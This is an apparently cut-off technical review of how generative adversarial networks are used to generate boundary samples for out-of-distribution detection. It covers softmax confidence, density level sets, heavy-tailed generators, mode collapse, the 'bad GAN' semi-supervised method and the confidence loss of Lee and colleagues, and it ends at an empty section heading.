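# Generative adversarial networks for modelling distribution tails and decision boundaries in out-of-distribution detection

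## Out-of-distribution inputs, distribution tails and GANs

Out-of-distribution detection is recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that sorts road users into pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists. Given a deer, it may return "car" with high confidence. If the software could flag the deer instead, the vehicle could switch to a safe fallback mode.

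The confidence figure comes from the softmax function. The network's last layer produces one real number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the deer image logits of 6 for car, 3 for truck, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cyclist. The exponentials are about 403, 20, 2.7 and 1, so "car" receives 94%. Logits of −4, −7, −9 and −10 would give the same 94%, because only the differences between logits matter. The 94% therefore compares "car" only with the other three classes and does not measure how much the image resembles a car.

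### Detection as a score and a threshold

A detector adds a second decision: whether an input comes from the training distribution (in-distribution, ID) or a different one (out-of-distribution, OOD). It computes a score $S(x)$, higher for more abnormal inputs, and flags $x$ when $S(x) \geq \lambda$ for a threshold $\lambda$. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, states the task in this form, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) still describes thresholding a classifier's outputs or internal features as the dominant approach. When only normal data without class labels is available, the same task is called anomaly detection.

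Many of the experiments use three small image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from photographed house numbers.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the standard baseline score, the maximum softmax probability, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The score is the largest class probability, and a low value suggests an OOD input. The deer above, at 94%, would probably be missed. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, its average confidence was 91%, but the score still ranked a correctly classified digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. *VOLTA* (2026) calls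 it the simplest and most widely used baseline, and *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) also begins its account of the field with it. Newer scores often beat it, but Zhang and colleagues found no method that came first on every dataset.

### Support, tails and two kinds of boundary

In a simple two-dimensional example, class A is centred five units left of the origin and class B five units right, and each is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The class boundary, where a classifier switches from A to B, is the vertical line halfway between them. The support boundary, which separates the data from everything else, is a pair of circles, one around each centre, with a radius of 2.45 units. About 95% of the points in each class lie inside their circle.

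A classifier that fits these clouds perfectly assigns a point 40 units directly above the centre of B to B with the same near-certainty as the centre itself, because its confidence depends only on horizontal distance from the line. The deer is a point of this kind. A point midway between the clouds lies on the class boundary and outside both circles, so the maximum-softmax score would correctly flag it. But if the clouds overlapped, the class boundary would run through normal data, and low confidence would mean only that an input was ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

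Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the formal versions. The support of a distribution with density $p$ is the set of points where $p(x) > 0$. For a Gaussian this is the whole plane, so strictly speaking the support has no edge at all. What detectors look for is a density level set,

$$C_\alpha = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\},$$

the smallest region that holds a share of at least $1 - \alpha$ of the probability. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it gives the two discs. Its edge is a contour of constant density, and in practice "support boundary" means such a contour at a low density. The sparse fringe around it is the tail.

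Statisticians use "tail" differently, to mean the extreme values of a single quantity, such as a river's height or a day's trading loss. Extreme value theory describes how far a variable $X$ overshoots a high threshold $u$. The standard model for the overshoot is the generalized Pareto distribution, whose tail index $\xi$ sets how slowly the probability of large values falls. *Pareto GAN* (2021) calls a distribution heavy-tailed when $\xi > 0$. With $\xi = 0.5$ and a scale of 1, the chance that an overshoot is larger than 10 is $(1 + 0.5 \cdot 10)^{-2}$, or about 3%, compared with less than 0.005% for an exponential tail of the same scale.

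Some generative networks model this kind of tail. *ExGAN* (2020) generates extreme samples. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, also covers Tail-GAN, which simulates financial scenarios with realistic tail risk and is unrelated to the OOD detector TailGAN. An extreme event such as a once-in-a-century flood is a real draw from the distribution, so a good model generates it at the right frequency. A boundary sample is instead generated on or just outside the support boundary to mark where the data end.

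### Why the plane misleads in high dimensions

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions, where the picture of dots thinning out from a dense centre no longer applies. For a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, 90% of samples lie between about 26.8 and 29.2 units from the centre. Almost no samples fall near the centre, even though the density there is about $10^{170}$ times the density at a distance of 28. This is because the probability of a sample landing at a given distance is the density there multiplied by the volume of a thin shell, and that volume grows as the 783rd power of the radius. Up to about 28 units, this growth outweighs the fall in density.

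Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a 784-dimensional Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample ever looks grey. A density threshold that keeps 95% of the probability would still accept the grey image, because the region it accepts is a solid ball of radius about 29.2 centred on that image.

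Trained models show a similar mismatch. Glow, a generative model that computes a density for every image, assigns higher density to SVHN house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs in its training set, although its samples never resemble house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether an input's log-density is close to the average for normal data, and flagging values that are too high as well as too low. The shell argument is exact for Gaussians, but *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that it is hard to extend to general distributions with the same guarantee.

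A deeper objection comes from Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Density depends on the coordinates in which one writes the data down. If an invertible function $f$ re-describes every input, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it. Take a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the value 0 has about 90 times the density of the value −3. Replace each value by its percentile. The result is uniform between 0 and 1, and the two points now have equal density, though nothing about the underlying objects has changed.

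Low density identifies anomalies only relative to a chosen representation. A density contour in pixel space will flag different inputs from one in the feature space of a trained network. Ruff and colleagues note that, pixel by pixel, a dog with cat-like fur can be closer to some cats than those cats are to cats of other breeds. Any method that places samples "at the edge of the data" depends on a choice of representation, which is often not justified.

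### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the sample generator on which the boundary methods build. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one quantity:

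$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator scores real data near 1, the second when it scores generated data near 0.

In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of noise, and adjusts $D$ to raise the quantity. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts $G$ to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues updated each network once per round.

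Early in training, this loss gives the generator only a weak gradient. If the discriminator scores a poor sample at 0.01, the slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to the discriminator's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

With unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks are not guaranteed to reach this solution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the alternating steps as a practical method, since the usual conditions for global convergence do not hold. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different noise inputs to nearly the same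 output.

The original GAN has two drawbacks for finding the boundary of a data distribution. It gives no density value for an input, so it provides no density contour to use as the boundary. It also targets the bulk of the data, and a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere cannot distinguish the centre of the distribution from its boundary. Methods for generating boundary samples therefore have to change the loss or add to the training.

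### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher abnormality score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose there are 20 ID inputs, of which ten score below 0.10, nine score between 0.20 and 0.30, and one scores 0.60. Five OOD inputs score 0.15, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The OOD input at 0.15 outranks 10 of the ID inputs, the next two outrank 19 each, and the last two outrank all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 88 of the 100 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

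Unlike AUROC, TNR at 95% TPR uses a fixed threshold. It is the true negative rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, count ID inputs as positive, so the threshold is the one that accepts 95% of them. In the example, a threshold of 0.30 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs and flags everything above it. This catches four of the five OOD inputs, so the TNR is 80%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs missed, here 20%.

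The convention needs checking in every paper. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their false positive rate at 95%, read literally, is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of OOD inputs. To detect all five OOD inputs in the example, the threshold must drop to 0.15, which flags ten of the 20 normal inputs. The same scores then give a false positive rate of 50% instead of 20%.

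Test protocols matter at least as much. In leave-one-out evaluation, one class is anomalous and the rest are normal. With CIFAR-10, this gives 9,000 normal test images and 1,000 anomalous ones, and experimenters repeat the test for each class. One-class evaluation treats a single class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) describes the one-class version as ubiquitous and leave-one-out as less common, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses ten one-class problems each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Results from one protocol are a poor guide to results from the other, because nine normal classes form a large, irregular region and the held-out class may sit in a gap inside it.

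Other tests take the anomalies from a different dataset, for instance SVHN against CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that simple image statistics are often enough to distinguish two datasets, so a good result does not necessarily show that a detector recognises content. They recommend leave-one-out tests and discourage one-class tests, because real one-class problems usually concern subtle variations of the same object. They also avoid AUROC when anomalies are rare, because it ignores their rarity and gives overly optimistic results, which is a serious concern in driving.

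Zhang and colleagues address part of the dataset problem by reporting results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD inputs are photographs of other objects, and far-OOD inputs are digits, textures and scenes. The maximum-softmax baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.880 on the near group and 0.907 on the far group.

### The common plan

GAN-based methods for this task train a generator to produce samples on or just outside the support boundary, and a detector to separate those samples from the normal data. In use, they flag any input that the detector classifies as generated.

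*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) recounts an older result that provides part of the justification. Given unlimited data, a binary classifier that separates normal data from uniform random noise recovers a density level set. But uniform noise in 784 dimensions almost never lands near a digit, so with a finite sample the detector can place its boundary almost anywhere between the digits and the noise.

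Lee and colleagues showed the same effect in two dimensions. They placed two Gaussian classes in a square from −50 to 50 on each axis and trained a classifier to give equal class probabilities on 100 artificial outliers. When the outliers were scattered over the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident in areas near the data. Drawing all 100 from −20 to 20 on each axis instead made it confident only around the data, with nearly equal class probabilities across the rest of the square.

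Generated outliers that are close enough to overlap the normal data teach the detector to reject normal data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) aims to generate samples that can be separated from real data but are not trivially easy to detect. The samples also need to cover most of the support boundary, not just one stretch of it, so mode collapse directly threatens detection. This approach also assumes that what a detector learns at the boundary carries over to the space beyond it. Lee and colleagues offered this as an intuition, and an example with 100 points in a two-dimensional square is weak evidence that it holds in 784 dimensions.

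## Why an ordinary GAN does not mark the edge of its data

The discriminator of an ordinary, well-trained GAN does not work as an out-of-distribution detector, although it would be the simplest choice because it is already trained to separate real data from generated samples. This failure follows directly from the training loss.

### The optimal discriminator

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the data and $q(x)$ the density of the generator's samples. For a fixed generator, training the discriminator maximises

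$$\int \big[\,p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

A discriminator with unlimited capacity can take any value at one point regardless of its values elsewhere, so the problem splits into a separate maximisation at each $x$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives the result of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Where the data are three times as dense as the generated samples, the discriminator's score is 0.75. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this discriminator as a local density ratio. It compares the two densities at a point but does not measure either one alone.

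Putting $D^*$ back into the objective gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far $p$ and $q$ each lie from their average, and it is zero only when they are equal. The best generator therefore has $q = p$, and $D^*$ is then one half at every point of the support. Outside the support, both densities are zero and the formula for $D^*$ gives 0/0. No real or generated sample falls there, so the loss is the same whatever the discriminator outputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. A real network still returns a number for a deer or a patch of noise, but that number depends on its architecture and training history, so training the generator successfully does not give the discriminator a boundary around the data.

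A nearly perfect generator is no more helpful. Suppose the data follow a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the generator produces a Gaussian with the right centre but a spread 10% too small. The optimal discriminator's score, $D^*$, is 0.47 at the centre and 0.94 five standard deviations out, so it rates an extreme outlier as far more "real" than a typical value. If the spread is instead 10% too large, the same outlier scores 0.11. The score in the tail depends on the generator's remaining error, which nobody controls.

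Early in training, the supports of the real and generated distributions may not overlap. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) covers this case, in which the optimal discriminator outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated samples. Any surface in the gap between the two sets separates them equally well, so this discriminator does not locate the support boundary either.

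One remedy is to place $q$ just outside the support of $p$ instead of matching it to $p$. By the same formula, $D^*$ is then near 1 on the data and near 0 around them. Lee and colleagues change the generator's loss to move $q$ there, and Fence GAN changes both that loss and the discriminator's.

### Generators with tails that are too light

A generator's architecture limits how often it can produce extreme values. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most $L$ times that distance. Most common layers have such a constant, and so do networks built from them.

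Take a generator with one-dimensional Gaussian noise, $L = 3$ and $G(0) = 0$. An output with magnitude above 15 requires noise with magnitude above 5, which occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. Now suppose the real data follow a Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, with tail index $\xi = 0.5$. These data exceed 15 in magnitude about once in 226 draws. However long the generator trains, it produces such values at least 7,000 times less often than the data do. A larger $L$ moves the shortfall further out but does not remove it. With many noise dimensions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same limit for any single output whose median is zero.

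In *Pareto GAN*, Huster and colleagues work out which tails each generator design can produce. Bounded noise, such as a uniform draw, always gives bounded output. When they trained a generator with bounded noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, every sample fell between −15 and 15. With Gaussian noise, the output is either bounded or has a Gaussian tail. Their proof covers piecewise linear networks, which include those built from ReLU units. Far enough out, such a network is linear, so it stretches the tail of the noise without changing its shape. Exponentiating the output, a common trick, gives a heavier, lognormal tail, but the tail index is still zero.

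Their repair is to start from heavy-tailed noise. They estimate $\xi$ from the training data, draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and feed the network

$$Z = \frac{U^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi}.$$

With $\xi = 0.5$, one draw in 10,000 exceeds 198, compared with 3.7 for a standard Gaussian. If the output is unbounded, its tail index matches that of the noise. For data with several dimensions, raising each output to its own power lets each have a different tail index.

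The loss must also change. When $\xi \geq 1$, the mean does not exist, so standard distances between distributions can be infinite, and the gradients become unstable. Huster and colleagues make the loss finite by replacing the distance $\lVert x - y\rVert$ with $\lVert x - y\rVert^{1/\gamma}$ for some $\gamma > \xi$.

The error in the tail is the area between the real and generated curves on a log-log plot. For the intervals between 136 million keystrokes, the full method had an error of 21.1, compared with 41.0 for the exponentiated generator and 59.5 for the Gaussian one. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, the full method had an error of 28 and the Gaussian generator 132. Heavy-tailed noise with the ordinary loss had an error of 197, so neither changing the noise nor changing the loss is sufficient by itself.

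Image pixels have a fixed range, so they cannot have heavy tails in this sense. *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi) instead measures how extreme an image is by a single number computed from the whole image. For its data, daily rainfall maps of the United States, that number is total rainfall. The user requests a map with so much total rainfall that only a share $\tau$ of days exceed it.

They shift the training set towards the tail in rounds because few real maps are that extreme. In each round they train a GAN, keep only the wettest real maps, and refill the set with the wettest generated ones. They run ten rounds and keep 75% of the remaining real maps each time, which leaves about 5.6% at the end. A one-in-1,000 event is then roughly a one-in-56 event in the shifted set. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals and train a final generator that takes the desired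 total as an extra input. A term in its loss penalises the relative gap between the requested total and the generated map's total.

The baseline was an ordinary GAN that generated maps until one came within 10% of the target. At $\tau = 0.01$, it took 7.6 seconds to produce 100 maps, while ExGAN took 0.002 seconds. At $\tau = 0.001$, the baseline found none in an hour. ExGAN also had a better Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of real and generated images (0.024 for ExGAN and 0.041 for the baseline, where lower is better). But by the last round, about 94% of ExGAN's training set was output from earlier generators, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantees.

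Both methods extend the tail along quantities chosen in advance, but a detector has to recognise inputs that fall outside the data in ways nobody specified.

### Missing clusters and bridges between clusters

Mode collapse affects the bulk of the data as well as the tail. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and attributed it to training the generator for too long between updates of the discriminator. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator minimizes its loss by mapping every noise input to the single point with the highest score. Gaps in the generator's coverage also tend to persist. $D^*$ is 1 in a region with data but no generated samples, but the generator's loss uses $D$ only at points it already generates, so the high score helps only if a slope leads to it from a generated sample.

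Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, identify a cause that better-timed updates cannot remove. Real data often form separate clusters, such as images of birds and cats with no realistic images in between. The generator is a continuous function and its input noise fills a connected region, so its outputs also form a connected region. It must therefore either omit clusters or place samples between them.

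In their simplest example, all the data lie at −2 and +2, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that reaches both points must pass through every value in between. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, the crossing takes at least $4/L$ of the noise interval, which has length 2, so at least a fraction $2/L$ of the samples fall in the gap. For $L = 20$, that is at least 10%. A steeper generator can put fewer samples in the gap, but the usual methods for stabilising training discourage steep generators.

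Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, turn this into a general limit for Gaussian noise. Suppose the data form two equally likely clusters a distance $d$ apart, and the generator samples both equally often. Let $a$ be its precision, the share of generated samples that fall on the support of the data. Then

$$a + \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(a/2)\right)^2} \leq 1,$$

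where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The proof starts from the two regions of noise space that map to the clusters. They must lie at least $d/L$ apart, and the isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on how much Gaussian probability the strip between them contains. If $d = L$, precision cannot exceed about 64%. A generator five times steeper can reach about 92%. With more clusters the problem worsens, and under further assumptions the maximum precision falls towards zero as their number grows.

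The strip can be seen in trained networks because the generator changes fastest there. For a mixture of nine Gaussians, Tanielian and colleagues discarded the 30% of samples at which the generator was steepest, and almost all the remaining samples lay on the data. On MNIST, discarding the steepest 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered recall, the share of real data the generator covers, from 93.7% to 91.8%. The steepest samples included shapes partway between a 0 and a 6. Khayatkhoei and colleagues instead use several generators, one per cluster, and learn the number of generators during training.

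An ordinary GAN thus produces some samples outside the support, but they make poor boundary samples because they lie between clusters. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds side by side, they would lie along a path from one cloud to the other, and a detector trained on them would learn nothing about a point 40 units above.

### The "bad GAN" and the complement generator

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) argued in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* that generated samples that lie outside the data can be more useful than realistic ones in semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Earlier researchers had given the classifier a reject class for generated samples and found that the generators that helped classification most did not produce the best images.

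In this set-up one network is both classifier and discriminator. It computes a feature vector $f(x)$ and gives class $k$ the logit $w_k^\top f(x)$, with the reject class fixed at zero. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\log P(y \mid x, y \leq K) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\log P(y \leq K \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\log P(K{+}1 \mid x).$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The other two are the GAN objective, with "real" replaced by "any of the $K$ real classes".

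Proposition 1 assumes a perfect generator, $q = p$, and a network of unlimited capacity. Any classifier that is optimal on the labelled examples can then have its $K$ logits shifted by a common amount at each input so that their exponentials sum to 1. This leaves the relative probabilities of the $K$ classes unchanged and gives the reject class a probability of $1/(1+1)$, or one half, which is the GAN optimum derived above. The shifted classifier therefore maximises the whole objective even if it labels new images badly, so the unlabelled data do not rule out any classifier that is optimal on the labelled examples.

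Proposition 2 describes a generator that does help. For each class, let $F_k$ be the part of feature space where the density of that class exceeds a threshold. These regions must be separated by gaps, each must contain at least one labelled example, and all of them must lie inside a bounded convex set $B$. A complement generator covers everything in $B$ outside the regions. Dai and colleagues also assume that training has succeeded in three respects:

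- the classifier labels every labelled example correctly;
- every class logit is negative on every generated sample;
- at least one class logit is positive on every unlabelled example.

With unlimited generated samples and bounded weights, the classifier then assigns every point of every $F_k$ to the right class.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the classifier assigns a point of class $k$ to class $j$, with a logit of 1 for $j$, and a labelled example of class $j$ has a logit of 2 for $j$. The line between their feature vectors crosses a gap, which the generator covers. Logits are linear in the features, so the logit for $j$ is between 1 and 2 everywhere on that line. This is a contradiction, because the logit for $j$ cannot be positive on generated samples. The class boundary must therefore run through the gaps, where data are sparse.

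This result is about class boundaries, and it supports OOD detection less than it may seem to. Dai and colleagues show that the set of feature vectors on which all class logits are negative is convex. If generated features enclosed a class, that class would also fall inside the set, and the classifier would reject it. The assumptions can therefore hold only if the generated features lie between the classes without surrounding them. In an experiment with two-dimensional features, most of the generated points did lie between the two classes. There is no guarantee outside $B$. Doubling a feature vector doubles every logit, so the classifier becomes more confident that an input belongs to a known class as the input moves farther out in that class's direction.

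### The loss and its results

No one can sample the complement directly in image space, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with three terms in the generator's loss:

$$\min_G \; -H(q) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log \hat p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p(x) > \epsilon]\big] + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} f(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The entropy term $H(q)$ rewards variety in the generated images, which counteracts mode collapse. A GAN gives no density from which to compute the entropy, so training uses one of two substitutes. The first penalises similar feature vectors within a batch, and the second trains an extra network to recover the input noise from the generated image.

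The middle term of the loss penalises generated images whose density exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. A separate model, PixelCNN++, estimates the density $\hat p$ of each image, and $\epsilon$ is set so that 10% of real images fall below it. Like any density, $\hat p$ depends on the choice of representation, which here is pixels.

Feature matching, the last term, keeps generated samples near the real data by pulling their average features towards those of the real data. When it is used alone, as in earlier work, some samples land in dense regions of real data, and a generator that has collapsed onto a few images can still match the average.

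Dai and colleagues compared the result with their own re-run of plain feature matching:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Feature matching | Bad GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 85.0 errors in 10,000 | 79.5 errors in 10,000 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 6.83% errors | 4.25% errors |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 16.14% errors | 14.41% errors |

The density threshold, which comes closest to generating at the edge, contributed little of this gain. The best CIFAR-10 model and the SVHN model in the table did not use it. Adding it on SVHN reduced the error only from 4.25% to 4.19%, because the generated images were already less likely than most real ones. On MNIST it accounts for the whole gain, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about ten errors. The entropy term produced the clearer improvements, which is evidence that coverage helps.

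In *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) independently re-ran the bad GAN and found two weaknesses. They compared it with Triple GAN, which trains on realistic samples. With 100 MNIST labels, both classified about 99% of test images correctly. With only 20 labels, the bad GAN's accuracy fell to 68%. Triple GAN reached 96% with hand-picked labelled examples and 77% with random ones, so part of the gap reflects the choice of examples. The bad GAN was also sensitive to batch size. Li and colleagues suggest that large batches make the generator collapse and leave gaps uncovered, while small ones let its samples drift away from the data.

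### How much of the complement is necessary?

Liu and Xiang (2020) disputed the theory in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* They proved that the conclusion of Proposition 1 holds for any generator, so the proposition cannot show that a perfect generator is especially unhelpful. The benefit in Proposition 2 therefore comes from its extra assumptions about features and gaps.

They also objected that requiring a full complement is too strong, because real data occupy a low-dimensional part of the space and a complement generator would have to produce every possible fake around it. The proof uses only one generated point, on the line between a misclassified point and a labelled example of the other class. An imperfect generator can produce such a point, provided each connected region of the data contains a labelled example. In a test with three discs and two classes, leaving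 one disc without labels made its classification unpredictable.

This correction is fair for classification, but the relaxation does not apply to OOD detection. One generated point between cats and dogs can help locate the border between them, but it does not teach a detector to reject a deer, a house number or noise. A detector has to reject inputs on every side of the data, so it still needs the broad coverage that Liu and Xiang consider unrealistic.

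*ScarceGAN* (Chakrabarty, Talwadker and Mukherjee, 2025), a preprint of a 2021 conference paper, later applied the loss outside image classification, to find online gaming players whose habits had become risky. Such cases make up at most about 0.1% of the data. The network has three classes of ordinary players, a class for risky ones, and an "unknown" class for players who are clearly not risky but fit none of the ordinary groups. The generator uses the three terms of Dai and colleagues, except that the discriminator's confidence replaces the density estimate.

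Of the held-out players the system flagged, 75.7% were risky, and it found 72.5% of all risky players. With an ordinary generator loss, the figures were 60% and 62%. The test set had only 52 risky players, so the gain in recall amounts to five or six people. It also had only about 450 ordinary players, so risky players were roughly a hundred times more common than in practice. On three days of real platform data, the system flagged between 1.5% and 6% of all players, so most of those flags must have been false alarms. The task is easier than OOD detection in one respect, because the network trained on labelled examples of the class it had to find.

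## A classifier trained on generated boundary samples

Dai and colleagues use a separate density model to keep generated images outside the data distribution. Lee and colleagues replace it with the classifier's confidence, which takes less computation. They also use the generated samples for OOD detection instead of semi-supervised learning. Their method trains a classifier, a generator and a discriminator together, but detection uses only the classifier and an ordinary score, such as the maximum softmax probability.

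### The confidence loss

Let $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives to class $y$ for input $x$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ give equal probability to all $K$ classes. The confidence loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

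The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards correct labels on ID data. The second, with weight $\beta$, penalises any departure from equal class probabilities on OOD samples. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which here equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P_\theta(k \mid x).$$

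With ten classes, the penalty is 0 when every class has probability 0.1. If one class has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the average log-probability is −4.15 and $\log 10$ is 2.30, so the penalty is about 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one class has 0.9991 and the others have 0.0001 each, the penalty is 5.99 nats, and it has no upper limit.

The slope of the penalty with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. With ten classes, a sample that the classifier labels with 91% confidence gives a slope of 0.81 for the top logit, so training pushes that logit down. If the classifier already assigns every class equal probability, the slope is zero and the sample contributes no gradient through the penalty.

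### Adding the generator

The second term needs OOD samples, and no one can list every kind of input that a classifier might meet. Lee and colleagues let a generator supply them. For a fixed classifier, the GAN trains on

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

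The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which draws generated samples towards the data. The first term draws them towards inputs for which the classifier gives every class equal probability. If the classifier does this everywhere outside the data, the first term is zero there, and Lee and colleagues expect the GAN loss to draw samples to the outside points closest to the data. The generator should then learn to produce samples on the support boundary.

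The optimal discriminator $D^*$ from the previous section shows how far this reasoning holds. Suppose the data have a sharp edge, and the KL divergence is $\kappa$ everywhere inside it and 0 outside. With $D^*$ in place, the loss is lowest when the share of generated samples that fall on the data is

$$m = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{e^{\beta\kappa} - 1}\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1.85$ and $\beta = 1$, about 19% of the samples still land on normal data. With $\beta$ below about 0.37, all of them do, and the generator copies the data like an ordinary GAN. The samples that land outside can be anywhere, because $D^*$ is 0 at every point that only the generator reaches, so the loss is the same at all of them. In practice, samples are pulled towards the data because a trained discriminator's output declines gradually beyond the data's edge.

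Training the classifier on the same generated samples gives the joint objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, P_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Each round of training makes three updates in this order:

1. The discriminator update draws noise and real images, and raises the average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$.
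2. The generator update draws fresh noise, and lowers the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence on the generated images.
3. The classifier update draws fresh noise and labelled images, and lowers the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence on the generated ones.

Lee and colleagues claim that the algorithm is guaranteed to converge because it steadily decreases the objective. But the discriminator update increases the objective in every round, so this argument fails. Alternating updates can fail to converge even in a very small minimax game. Suppose one player changes $a$ to lower the product $ab$, and the other changes $b$ to raise it. If they take small gradient steps in turn, they circle the solution $a = b = 0$ forever.

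### Why sample near the data?

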